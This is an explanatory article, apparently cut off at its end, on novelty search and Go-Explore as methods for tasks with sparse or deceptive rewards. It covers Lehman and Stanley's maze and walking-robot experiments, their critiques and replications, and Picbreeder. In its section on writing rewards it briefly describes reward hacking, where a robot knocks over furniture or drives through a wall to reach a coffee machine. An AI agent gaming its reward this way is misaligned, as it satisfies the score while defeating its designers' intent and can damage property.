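# Novelty search and Go-Explore: exploring sparse or deceptive reward environments by seeking novelty

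## What are sparse and deceptive rewards, and why would a search ignore them?

Novelty search and Go-Explore are methods a computer program can use to find successful behaviour in tasks where the reward gives little useful guidance. Novelty search, an evolutionary method, breeds controllers for a robot or a game character and favours those that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of their scores. Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning method, keeps a list of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. In 2019, they published Go-Explore with Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and Jeff Clune at Uber AI Labs.

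### Learning by reward and by selection

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*. The aim is to find a policy whose trajectories bring in as much total reward as possible.

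A new policy is more or less random. When one of its trajectories earns more reward than usual, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions in that trajectory more likely. The agent must also keep trying actions it does not currently rate as best, or it would never find out that one of them is better. Most algorithms do this by adding a little randomness to the agent's choices.

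Evolutionary search works on a *population* of policies at once, say a hundred neural networks with different connection strengths. Each network controls the agent for a whole attempt, and a *fitness function* scores the outcome. *Selection* keeps the twenty networks with the highest scores and discards the rest. *Mutation* makes small random changes to copies of those twenty until the population is back to a hundred, and the cycle repeats. Many versions also combine parts of two parent networks. Fitness plays the role of reward in reinforcement learning, so the word "reward" can stand for both.

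A typical evolutionary algorithm learns only from the final score of an attempt, while a reinforcement learning algorithm can also learn from the order in which actions and rewards came. Both make random variations on what they already have, score them, and move towards whatever scored higher. This works only if the variations sometimes differ in score and a higher score usually means that the agent is on its way to the goal. Sparse rewards break the first condition, and deceptive rewards break the second.

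### Sparse reward

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both problems with a household robot that has to find its way to a coffee machine. The simplest scheme rewards the robot only when it arrives. This describes the task exactly, and the robot can't earn the reward by doing anything else. But the reward is also *sparse*, because it comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. Until the robot first arrives, every attempt scores zero, whether it ends just short of the machine or the robot only spins on the spot.

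Suppose an agent chooses at random from 18 actions at each step, the number available to a program playing an Atari video game (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button), and the reward requires ten exact actions in a row. The agent gets each step right with probability 1/18, so it gets all ten right with probability 1/18¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.6 trillion. At a million attempts per second, the agent would take 41 days on average to get its first reward. If the task needed twenty exact actions, it would take about 400 billion years.

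Real tasks are usually easier than this, because many different sequences will work. Random play in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). Even so, as the paper argues, when a reward depends on a chain of separate feats, the chance of random success is the product of the chances of each feat, so the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

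Language models face the same difficulty when developers train them as agents that write code or operate software over many turns. One common method has the model attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, which is why *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats exploration as the central problem on hard tasks.

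Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculated how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, eight attempts give a usable group in 34% of cases and 32 attempts in 81%. They therefore made more attempts and kept the hard tasks that other developers had thrown out as harmful. With these changes and several measures to keep training stable, an open model of 14 billion parameters gained more than 50 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write and run code to operate everyday applications. In February 2026 it topped the public leaderboard.

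That is good evidence that sparse reward doesn't always prevent learning, but it depends on a model that already succeeds occasionally. By the same formula, a task with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 1,600 attempts for an 80% chance of a usable group, and at 1 in 3.6 trillion no feasible number of attempts is enough. A language model starts with a lot of knowledge about how people do things. An untrained network in a robot or a video game starts with none, and its success rate on a long task can be effectively zero.

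### Deceptive reward

The obvious fix, rewarding the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the coffee machine, can leave it stuck. This reward gives each attempt a different score, so the algorithm can learn from the start. But suppose the machine is just behind a wall, and the only door is several metres back the way the robot came. The robot will go up to the wall and stay there, because any move towards the door lowers its score.

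Such a reward is *deceptive* because the small changes that improve it lead away from the best solution. The spot against the wall is a *local optimum*, a place that scores higher than anything a small change can reach, although a better solution exists further away. The door is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate state or behaviour from which the goal becomes reachable, whether or not it scores well itself. Lehman and Stanley's best-known test of novelty search, a maze with dead ends close to the goal, poses the same problem. Longer training is little help here because it mostly makes the robot better at driving up to the wall, whereas with a sparse reward it would at least give the robot more chances of a lucky success.

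Rewards can be deceptive even where there are no walls. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the victim pulls. To escape, the victim must first push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. They also describe a two-legged robot rewarded for the distance it covers. Early in training it can only fall over, so the reward favours the robot that falls the farthest, and lunging forward is probably a poor start for learning to walk. The timing of rewards can also be deceptive. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) gives the example of someone going to the 100th floor. Taking the stairs is rewarded immediately, while waiting for the elevator earns nothing, but the elevator gets there sooner.

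A sensible-looking addition to a sparse reward can make it deceptive as well. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, imagine a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Survivors are few, so the reward is sparse. If the designers also penalise damage to the robot, early exploration brings many penalties and hardly any survivors, and the robot learns to stay where it is. Similarly, in the Atari game Pitfall, where many actions lose a few points and treasure is rare, standard algorithms learn to stand still or pace near the start. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term *hard-exploration problem* for tasks whose reward is too sparse or too deceptive for ordinary trial and error.

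In 1987 David Goldberg gave "deception" a technical sense in evolutionary computation, which concerns how small pieces of a genome combine. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. This makes deception hard to recognise before someone has run the algorithm and it has failed. Researchers also disagree about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that some researchers considered the idea overrated, while another had concluded that every challenging problem contains some deception. Their own rule of thumb is that the risk grows with ambition, because the further away a goal is, the harder it is to write a reward that leads all the way to it.

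### Why a better reward is hard to write

It is fair to blame the designer of the coffee machine reward for not measuring the walking distance through the door. That measurement requires already knowing the route, however, and in harder tasks the route is what the search is supposed to find. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out that a good reward has to give credit for the stepping stones as well as the goal, and the stepping stones often leave the measured performance unchanged or make it worse.

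Designers have tried to supply intermediate rewards by hand. In incremental evolution, an experimenter breaks a task into a series of easier ones, each with its own reward, and moves the population through them in order of difficulty. This can work, but only if the experimenter understands the task well enough to name the stages in order. Detailed rewards also invite *reward hacking*, in which the agent collects the reward in ways the designer never intended. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over furniture or drives through a wall to reach its coffee machine. Pu and colleagues had a similar but milder concern about AppWorld, where automatic tests check each finished task. They rewarded the model only for passing every test, rather than for the fraction it passed, because partial credit can encourage an approach that is wrong from the start.

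Other remedies keep the reward unchanged but make the search follow it less strictly. Fitness sharing makes similar candidates compete mainly with each other, which keeps the population from crowding onto a single peak. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which lets a search escape a shallow local optimum. Lehman and Stanley grant that such techniques help on some problems, but object that the reward still sets the direction, so these searches will also get stuck in a landscape full of local optima. They considered it an open question whether any method that relies on the reward alone can cope with a sufficiently uninformative one, which is a reason to try other approaches but does not prove that they are necessary.

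### Using a record of past attempts

A search that has earned no reward still produces a record of what it has tried. The central idea behind both novelty search and Go-Explore is that this record can guide the search when the reward cannot.

A toy problem called the blind cliff walk shows how much such a record might help. An agent starts at one end of a row of N states, and the only reward is at the other end. One action moves it a step forward, and the other drops it off the cliff and returns it to the start. Random trial and error needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward. Salimans and Chen gave the agent a recording of one successful walk and let it begin each attempt from a state in that recording, first near the end and then progressively earlier. Learning time then grew with N². For 20 states, ignoring constant factors, that means 400 steps instead of about a million.

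Their agent had a demonstration to start from. A search without one can build its own record, working forward from the start, by storing every new state it reaches and beginning later attempts from those states. In the earlier case of 18 actions and ten exact steps, suppose that any wrong action ends the attempt, as on the cliff. An agent acting at random from the latest stored state finds the next one after 18 tries on average. The whole chain takes about 180 tries, compared with 3.6 trillion without the record, and the search uses no reward until the last step.

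The example favors novelty seeking because only the right action on the cliff leads anywhere new. If each of the 18 actions always led to a different new state, the record would need trillions of entries and the advantage would disappear. The case for seeking novelty therefore rests on the assumption that a great many ways of acting lead to far fewer meaningfully different outcomes.

Lehman and Stanley argue that this holds in many practical tasks. A neural network can have endlessly many settings, but physics and the robot's body limit what the robot can do. If only the robot's final position counts, a room of ten metres by ten contains only a hundred different outcomes at a resolution of one metre, however many networks lead to each. Searching for new behaviour can also lead to better behaviour, even when the search doesn't reward it directly. Once the search has found the few ways the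 two-legged robot can fall over, the robot can only do something new by staying upright a little longer. A random walk may cover the same ground repeatedly, but novelty search keeps a record of past behaviour and gives no reward for repeating it.

None of this gives the search a direction toward the goal. Novelty is a proxy for stepping stones that nobody can identify in advance, and it may be a poor one in environments where endless variety is possible without getting closer to the goal. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for tasks with deceptive rewards, natural limits on what the agent can do and an intuitive way to describe its behaviour.

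Novelty search stores descriptions of past behaviours and breeds from the policies whose behaviour differs most from those on record and from the rest of the population. It checks the goal only to know when to stop. Go-Explore stores the states it has reached and how to get back to each one. It returns to one of these states without exploring on the way, then tries new actions from there.

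## Where did novelty search come from, and how does it work?

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, linked deceptive reward to a problem in artificial life, a field that simulates living systems on computers. Evolution on Earth has produced new species for billions of years, but simulated evolution tends to stall. Researchers had seldom discussed the two problems together. Lehman, a doctoral student at the University of Central Florida, and Stanley, his supervisor, presented the paper at the Artificial Life conference in Winchester, England, in August 2008.

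### Open-ended evolution

Many artificial life researchers hope to achieve *open-ended evolution*, which never stops producing new and more complex forms. They usually build a simulated world with no goal beyond survival and reproduction, and see what evolves. In Tierra, an early example, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer. In several runs, parasites appeared, followed by programs that were immune to them. In PolyWorld, simulated creatures began to flock and forage although nobody had programmed them to. But innovation eventually slowed in both systems. A later world called Geb passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution, but its organisms were still far less varied and complex than those in nature.

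Many researchers concluded that the simulated worlds needed to be more detailed and lifelike. Lehman and Stanley proposed a shortcut, based on Russell Standish's summary of open-ended evolution as the question of when a system will continue to produce novel forms. If the goal is novel forms, a program can reward novelty directly, without simulating an ecology, on any task where someone can measure how much two behaviours differ.

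Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that most of their colleagues defined open-endedness more strictly, as the continued production of traits that help organisms survive. A robot that stops in a slightly different spot on every attempt keeps producing novelty, but Lehman and Stanley conceded in *Abandoning Objectives* that a human observer would find the result underwhelming.

They also drew on a dispute in biology over why some lineages become more complex. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that selection need not favour complexity. Life began near the minimum complexity that a cell needs to reproduce, so random drift could only increase it. Michael Lynch, another biologist, argued that his colleagues neglect processes other than selection. Thomas Miconi, who worked in artificial life, and Karl Sigmund, in evolutionary game theory, pointed out that strong selection can even hold innovation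 back. It keeps evolution close to organisms that already do well and, like a deceptive reward, blocks any improvement that requires several harmful steps first.

Lehman and Stanley describe this view as controversial, and it supports their method less directly than they suggest. Gould and Lynch were writing about change that happens without selection, whereas novelty search selects strongly for difference instead of performance. Lehman and Stanley write that there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty, but they mention some partial parallels. A species that finds a new way to live can escape its competitors, and some animals prefer mates with a rare appearance. The method can work on a robot whichever side is right about biology.

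Researchers had rewarded programs for novelty before novelty search. Jürgen Schmidhuber had studied curiosity in reinforcement learning, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues had studied it in developmental robotics, which builds robots that learn in stages, somewhat as infants do. The 2008 paper does not cite their work, but the 2011 article does, and it notes that novelty search works over generations of evolution and is motivated by open-endedness.

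### The picture that turned into a car

Stanley traces the idea to Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Its about page credits the site's concept to Jimmy Secretan, a graduate student in Stanley's research group, who built it with four fellow students. A visitor saw 15 variations on an image and picked the most appealing. The site then mutated the small network that had generated that image to produce 15 new variations. Visitors could publish their results, and others could continue from any published image. Secretan and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted more than 7,500 published images, over 2,500 of them by one enthusiast.

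In 2007, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, Stanley was breeding variations of an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. He kept breeding it until he had a sports car. If he had set out to breed a car, he would have had no reason to pick an alien. He then traced the ancestry of other striking images on the site and found that nearly all descended from something that looked completely different. In UCF's *Dr. Ken Stanley and the Myth of the Objective (Part II)* (2015), he said, "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car."

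The 2008 paper doesn't mention Picbreeder, however. In a blog post about his research, Lehman says the inspiration was natural evolution's tendency to accumulate new forms. Lehman and Stanley do use Picbreeder in a later chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), as an example of a successful search with no overall goal. These accounts are compatible, and the car did come before the paper, but the evidence for its role is Stanley's recollection years later.

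Stanley's group also tested whether a direct search could have found the same pictures. They used published images as targets and ran Picbreeder's own algorithm with a program, instead of people, selecting the pictures that most resembled the target. In his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley calls the results after 30,000 generations "terrible". His explanation is that the stepping stones to a skull don't look like skulls, so a program that selects for resemblance discards them.

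This is good evidence that resemblance is a deceptive reward, but it doesn't show that novelty is a good replacement. Picbreeder's visitors chose images that interested them, and a person can see the beginnings of a face in a blob. Novelty is a much cruder criterion, but a computer can calculate it.

### The algorithm step by step

Novelty search can use almost any evolutionary algorithm. The experimenter replaces the fitness function with a measure of novelty and leaves the rest alone. The procedure is as follows:

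1. Let each network control the agent for one whole attempt. A robot in Lehman and Stanley's maze gets 400 time steps.
2. Summarise the attempt in a *behaviour description*, a short list of numbers. For the maze, these are the two coordinates of the place where the robot ends up.
3. Compute the *novelty score*, the average distance from this description to its k nearest neighbours in the current population and in an *archive* of past behaviours.
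4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next networks from those with the highest novelty scores.
6. Check separately whether the agent has reached the goal, and stop if it has. This check has no influence on which networks breed.

In symbols, the novelty score of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and dist is the distance between two behaviour descriptions. A high score means that few earlier attempts ended in anything similar. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15 and found that moderate changes to it made little difference.

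The experimenter chooses the behaviour description and the distance measure, which together determine what counts as new. If behaviour is described by a robot's end position, two robots stuck in the same corner count as almost identical, whatever routes they took. A robot that never leaves the start counts as very different from one that reaches the goal, but reaching the goal earns no extra score. Lehman and Stanley claim that the results can justify the effort of setting this up, not that it is easier than setting up an ordinary reward.

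The archive stops the search from repeatedly returning to areas it has already explored. Without this record, a part of the maze would soon count as new again after the population moved away. The novelty score needed to enter the archive starts at 3.0. It drops by 5% if 2,500 attempts pass without a new entry, and rises by 20% if more than four behaviours enter in that time. Every behaviour also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score, which adds about 250 entries over a full run of 250,000 attempts.

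Novelty search also compares each new robot with the current population, because otherwise many robots could reach the same new corner at once and all count as novel. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 and, according to Lehman and Stanley, found that using the population and the archive together worked better than using the archive alone. Each comparison gets slower as the archive grows, but in their maze Lehman and Stanley could cap the archive at 250 entries, dropping the oldest first, without a significant loss of performance.

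### A worked example

Suppose a behaviour description is a single number, such as how far along a corridor a robot stopped. The record contains four behaviours, at 0, 1, 2 and 10. The program scores three new behaviours, at 1.5, 6 and 11, comparing each with those four only.

| Newcomer | Distances to its two nearest neighbours | Score with k = 2 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
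| 6 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 and 9 | 5 | 1 |

With k = 2, the robot at 11 is the most novel. It has one close neighbour, but the next is 9 away, so that end of the corridor counts as barely explored. With k = 1, only the neighbour at 10 matters, so the robot at 11 scores 1 and the robot at 6 scores higher, with 4. A larger k therefore requires more visits before an area stops counting as novel.

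Now suppose k = 2 and the behaviour at 11 enters the archive. A second robot that stops there has neighbours at distances of 0 and 1, so it scores only 0.5. The robot at 6 still scores 4 and becomes the better parent. The search moves on because visiting a place lowers the reward for stopping there again.

The example also shows that novelty search can find a goal in a crowded part of the behaviour space only by accident, while heading elsewhere. If the goal is at 1.6, the robot that stopped at 1.5 has almost reached it but has the lowest novelty score of the three. Even a robot that stopped at exactly 1.6 would score only 0.5. It would count as a success under the separate check, but the novelty score wouldn't steer the search towards the goal.

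### Growing networks from simple to complex

Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). Stanley and Miikkulainen developed NEAT in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002) to evolve both the layout of a neural network and its connection strengths. They explain in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004) that NEAT begins with networks that have no hidden nodes, the processing units between the inputs and the outputs. Over many generations, mutations add nodes and connections to networks that already work. In the maze experiments, each new network had a 10% chance of gaining a connection and a 0.5% chance of gaining a node.

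Networks with different layouts are hard to combine, because it isn't obvious which part of one parent corresponds to which part of the other. NEAT solves this by giving every new part a permanent label when it first appears and matching parts with the same label. It also protects recent additions, which may need time to become useful, by sorting the networks into species according to the labels they share and reducing competition between species.

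Lehman and Stanley argue that this growth gives novelty search with NEAT a useful order, roughly from simple behaviours to complex ones, whereas a search for fitness goes roughly from low scores to high ones. A tiny network can produce only fairly simple behaviour, so the search has to begin there. Once it has used up the simple behaviours, it can find something new only with larger networks. Lehman and Stanley favour this order because simple solutions are generally preferable and the most complex behaviours are often chaotic and useless.

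The order is only approximate, since a bigger network can produce more complex behaviour but may still behave simply. The evidence that it helps is mixed. On the easier of two mazes, novelty search found networks with 25 connections on average, while fitness-based search found networks with 67. Lehman and Stanley suggest that deception hides the compact solutions from a fitness-based search. But novelty search also needed only about a third as many attempts, so NEAT had less time to add connections. Stronger evidence comes from Mouret's repetition of the experiment, in which the networks started with random layouts instead of minimal ones. Selecting for novelty alone was still the fastest way to solve the maze. Novelty search evidently didn't need growth from simple to complex in that maze, though such growth may help on harder tasks.

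### Why it is neither random nor exhaustive

Unlike a random walk, novelty search keeps a record of where it has been, in its archive. In 2008 Lehman and Stanley wrote that the archive effectively avoids backtracking, but in 2011 they claimed only that it mitigates backtracking. As a control, they also ran NEAT with random selection on the same mazes, and it did far worse than novelty search.

Novelty search still depends a good deal on chance. The algorithm can't send a robot to an empty corner, because it has no way to predict which network would get there. It can only mutate the networks whose robots stopped closest to unexplored ground and test where their offspring go. This works best if the offspring usually behave somewhat like their parents. If every mutation produced an unrelated behaviour, choosing novel parents would be no better than choosing them at random.

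Novelty search needs to cover only the different behaviours, not every possible network, so it isn't exhaustive either. It also builds on what it has found. Lehman compares this to skateboarding, where a professional is more likely than a beginner to invent a truly new trick. In the maze, a robot eventually has to drive straight and avoid walls to do anything new, much as the two-legged robot had to stay upright.

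Lehman and Stanley extend this reasoning to checkers. A beginner program that plays a world-class opponent loses every game, so it learns nothing from a reward for winning. Novelty search could instead look for new ways to lose until it ran out of them and found a way to win. They offered this only as an illustration, and it is much less convincing than the maze, because there are an enormous number of ways to lose at checkers. The search might never exhaust them unless the behaviour description grouped them into a manageable number of types.

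### How it differs from other ways of keeping diversity

Older methods of keeping a population varied, such as fitness sharing, still favour the fitter candidates within each group of similar ones. NEAT uses fitness sharing between its species, yet it rarely solved the harder maze when Lehman and Stanley rewarded getting closer to the goal. It groups networks into species by their structure, so networks from different species can still steer a robot into the same dead end.

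The method most similar to novelty search is the fitness uniform selection scheme of Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, which favours candidates with an unusual fitness score, whether high or low. Lehman and Stanley describe it as a search for novel fitness scores. In the maze, fitness is the distance to the goal, so the scheme treats all robots that stop equally far from the goal as identical, even if they are in opposite corners. It can therefore miss an important stepping stone because a robot in a dead end got the same score. Novelty search distinguishes the two places because it uses the position itself. Later quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites use fitness again, but only to compare candidates that behave alike.

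Some critics object that novelty is just another objective, since the algorithm still selects the highest-scoring behaviours. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective, in the usual sense, describes a place the search should reach, while novelty favours no particular place and changes with every new behaviour. The dispute is partly about words, but the two kinds of score do behave differently in practice. A robot that reaches a fixed goal earns the same reward however many others got there before it, whereas in the corridor example the score for stopping at 11 fell from 5 to 0.5 after a single visit.

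## Does searching for novelty reach goals that direct search misses?

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two simulated tasks, steering a robot through a maze and getting a two-legged robot to walk. On each task, they ran NEAT with the same settings for every method and changed only the score that decides which networks breed. On both tasks, novelty search did better than a search that rewarded progress, and the difference was very large in the harder of two mazes.

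### The two mazes

The maze robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that detect the goal's rough direction. Its network converts the readings into a turn and a push forwards or backwards. In *fitness-based search*, a robot scores higher the closer it stops to the goal in a straight line, ignoring walls. Lehman and Stanley compared this with novelty search based on the robot's end position and, as a control, with random scores. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 attempts per run. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal.

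Both mazes have dead ends that lead towards the goal. In the medium maze, a robot that follows part of the right route can outscore one stuck in a dead end. In the hard maze, the right route first passes through places where the robot scores much worse, so a robot that has learned only the beginning of the route scores lower than one stuck in a dead end.

| Score that decides who breeds | Medium maze | Hard maze |
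|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 18,274 attempts on average | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, after 35,109 attempts on average |
| Closeness to the goal | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 56,334 attempts on average | Solved in 3 of 40 runs |
| Random | Solved in 21 of 40 runs | Solved in 4 of 40 runs |

Compared with assigning random scores, rewarding closeness to the goal raised the number of successful runs in the medium maze from 21 to 40, so the reward helped, though slowly. In the hard maze it made no clear difference, since chance could easily explain the gap between 3 successes and 4.

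A map of where the robots stopped suggests why. Under fitness-based search they crowded into the dead ends, while under novelty search they spread fairly evenly through the maze. When a mutation sent a robot out of a dead end and into the right corridor, its score fell, so fitness-based search removed it. Random selection doesn't keep the population in the dead end, but because it doesn't preserve promising robots, it succeeds only when a series of mutations happens to lead to the goal. Novelty search breeds from the first robots to stop in a new stretch of corridor.

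Lehman and Stanley repeated the hard-maze experiment with a capped archive, and novelty search solved the maze in all 40 runs, so its earlier success there was not luck. In the medium maze, the number of attempts novelty search needed varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation (20,447 attempts) larger than the average. Novelty search was three times faster on average in that maze, and the difference is statistically significant, but a single run could easily be slower than a single run of fitness-based search.

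The successful robots from both methods typically drove straight through the maze to the goal. Searching for novelty need not produce robots that wander, because each network only had to learn one way of driving, even though the search as a whole covered many stopping places.

### The walking robot

A maze with dead ends near the goal suits novelty search fairly well, so Lehman and Stanley also chose a task that other researchers already considered difficult: making a simulated two-legged robot walk. The robot's legs have six joint movements in total, with small spheres for feet and knees that bend backwards like a bird's. Its network receives only two inputs, which indicate whether each foot is touching the ground. Each attempt ends after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot falls.

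Fitness-based search scored each robot by the square of the distance it travelled. Novelty search compared the robots' positions recorded once a second, so two robots with different gaits would count as different even if they ended up in the same place. Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness-based search. Only three of the 50 fitness-based runs passed four metres.

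The two methods also produced different kinds of gait. Walking requires a repeating rhythm, and 80% of the novelty runs found one. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on non-rhythmic gaits of fewer than four steps, such as a long lunge before a fall. A robot that develops a rhythm but trips at once travels less far than one that lunges well, so rewarding distance leads the search to discard it.

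Novelty search again produced networks about a third the size of those from direct search, with an average of 88 connections against 273. An earlier finish is a weaker explanation for the difference this time, because Lehman and Stanley followed both searches over the same number of attempts.

The walking result is less dramatic than the hard maze result, and novelty was more closely related to the goal than it sounds. Lehman and Stanley squared the distances in the behaviour description to match the fitness function. Along a straight line, robots at 2 and 3 metres then differ by 5 units (9 − 4), while robots at 10 and 11 metres differ by 21 (121 − 100). A robot that walks unusually far therefore gets an especially high novelty score, even though walking far was not an explicit goal of the search.

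### Was it a fair contest?

Lehman and Stanley considered the maze comparison fair because both scores depend only on where the robot stops. But novelty search uses more information about that position, because it compares both coordinates, while the fitness function reduces them to a single number. Boldi and Spector (2023) object to comparisons of this kind in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, arguing that methods that seek variety should be compared with methods that pursue several partial goals at once.

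For a maze, the partial goals might include matching the goal's horizontal position and its vertical position. A robot that gets one right can then survive however badly it does on the other, so the population stays varied without any reward for variety. If a search for variety still did better, its advantage would be due to the variety itself. Boldi and Spector proposed this test but did not run it.

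In an earlier experiment, Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by distance to the goal, which gave novelty search the same information as the fitness function. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, still better than searching by fitness, but it lost most of its advantage. Describing behaviour with a second coordinate evidently mattered a great deal.

Describing behaviours by the robot's coordinates gives the search a hint, because the goal is a place. The experimenters could have used the robot's average speed instead, but a search for new speeds would have done little to reward exploring the maze. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* describes the causes of the method's success as poorly understood, and looks for them in the choice of behaviour description. It introduces descendant fitness probability, a measure of how likely a network's descendants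 are to reach a given fitness. A behaviour description should help if it leads the search to breed from networks whose descendants do well, even when the networks themselves do badly.

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a simple reward-based search. In the maze task, the reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, which is a natural choice but works poorly in a maze designed to make it misleading. In the walking task, other researchers usually help the search by imposing symmetry or a rhythm, or by making the task easier at first. Lehman and Stanley left out this help to make the problem as hard and general as possible. Their results therefore compare novelty with an unassisted reward, and don't show that novelty search would beat a walking controller designed by specialists.

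Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. They present their experiments as evidence that a search can use information other than progress towards a goal. They note that novelty search has no tendency to refine a solution once it finds one, and suggest using an ordinary search to fine-tune its best results. Its advantage also depended on the maze's walls, and almost disappeared when they opened the hard maze to the empty space outside.

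### Other algorithms and other mazes

Mouret repeated the maze experiment with an algorithm that had none of NEAT's protection for unusual network structures, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of NEAT. His algorithm could also select for novelty and fitness at once, by keeping the candidates that no other candidate beats on both. According to Lehman and Stanley, adding fitness to novelty gave more exact solutions but took longer. *Novelty-based Multiobjectivization* reports that the combination was better at fine-tuning and needed a comparable number of iterations. In both accounts, the search got through the maze mainly by seeking novelty, and the reward helped with the last few steps.

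Other tests used *genetic programming*, which evolves small programs instead of neural networks. These programs are made of instructions such as "turn left". Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty*, reported that novelty search beat fitness-based search on a deceptive maze and on the artificial ant, a standard test in which a program guides an ant to food. Novelty search also evolved smaller programs than fitness-based search did in every version of the tasks.

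In their 2011 book chapter, Lehman and Stanley addressed the concern that their choice of maze had favored novelty search. They randomly generated 360 mazes, whose shortest routes to the goal ranged from 10 to 100 squares, and ran each method ten times on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than fitness-based search or random selection, and it improved more with extra generations. But all three methods got worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes above 80 squares. Deception is evidently only one source of difficulty. A long route also requires precise driving, and novelty search, which rewards stopping in new places, may run out of time before it produces a program that can drive that precisely.

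The most thorough independent test gave a less favourable result. Doucette's undergraduate thesis at Dalhousie University, *Novelty-Based Fitness Measures in Genetic Programming* (2010), used a version of the ant task called the Santa Fe Trail. The ant has 400 steps to find 89 pieces of food on a 32-by-32 grid, and sees only the square in front of it. The usual reward, the amount of food eaten, is deceptive because an ant can increase it by leaving the trail for nearby food and then fail to find its way back.

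Doucette compared this reward with two versions of novelty search and with an average of novelty and reward, using 500 runs for each. The best programs found with the ordinary reward ate 10% more food than those found with the better version of novelty search, and 7% more than those found with the average. No method found a program that ate all the food.

He then tried the programs on 100 new trails of the same kind. Performance fell the most for the programs bred for food, typically by 31%, compared with 21% for the better version of novelty search. Lehman and Stanley cite this as evidence that novelty search finds more general solutions. But the novelty programs had done worse on the original trails, and on the new ones they still ate about 3% less than the programs bred for food. Only the mixture did as well as the ordinary reward there. Doucette concluded that novelty might be useful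 where robustness is essential, but that it seemed less powerful in genetic programming than earlier work had suggested.

His version of novelty search may have been a weak one. It compared each ant with the archive but not with the current population, although Mouret had found that using both works better. It also described each ant by the order in which it ate the food, and compared these sequences position by position. An ant that followed the same path as another but ate one extra piece at the start would count as almost entirely different, so trivial changes could earn high novelty scores. These weaknesses might explain the poor result, but they also show that novelty search depends heavily on details the experimenter has to get right before knowing the answer.

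Novelty search did worse still at program synthesis, where the search has to find code that passes a set of test cases. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) found that it had very little success at synthesizing general-purpose programs. One likely reason, as with checkers, is that a program can fail in an enormous number of new ways without getting closer to a correct solution.

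### Breeding the same picture twice

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes in detail the attempt to breed published Picbreeder images again. Woolley and Stanley did 20 runs for each of six target images. They scored candidates by how closely the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, matched the target.

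| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | none | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | none | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | none | 74 |

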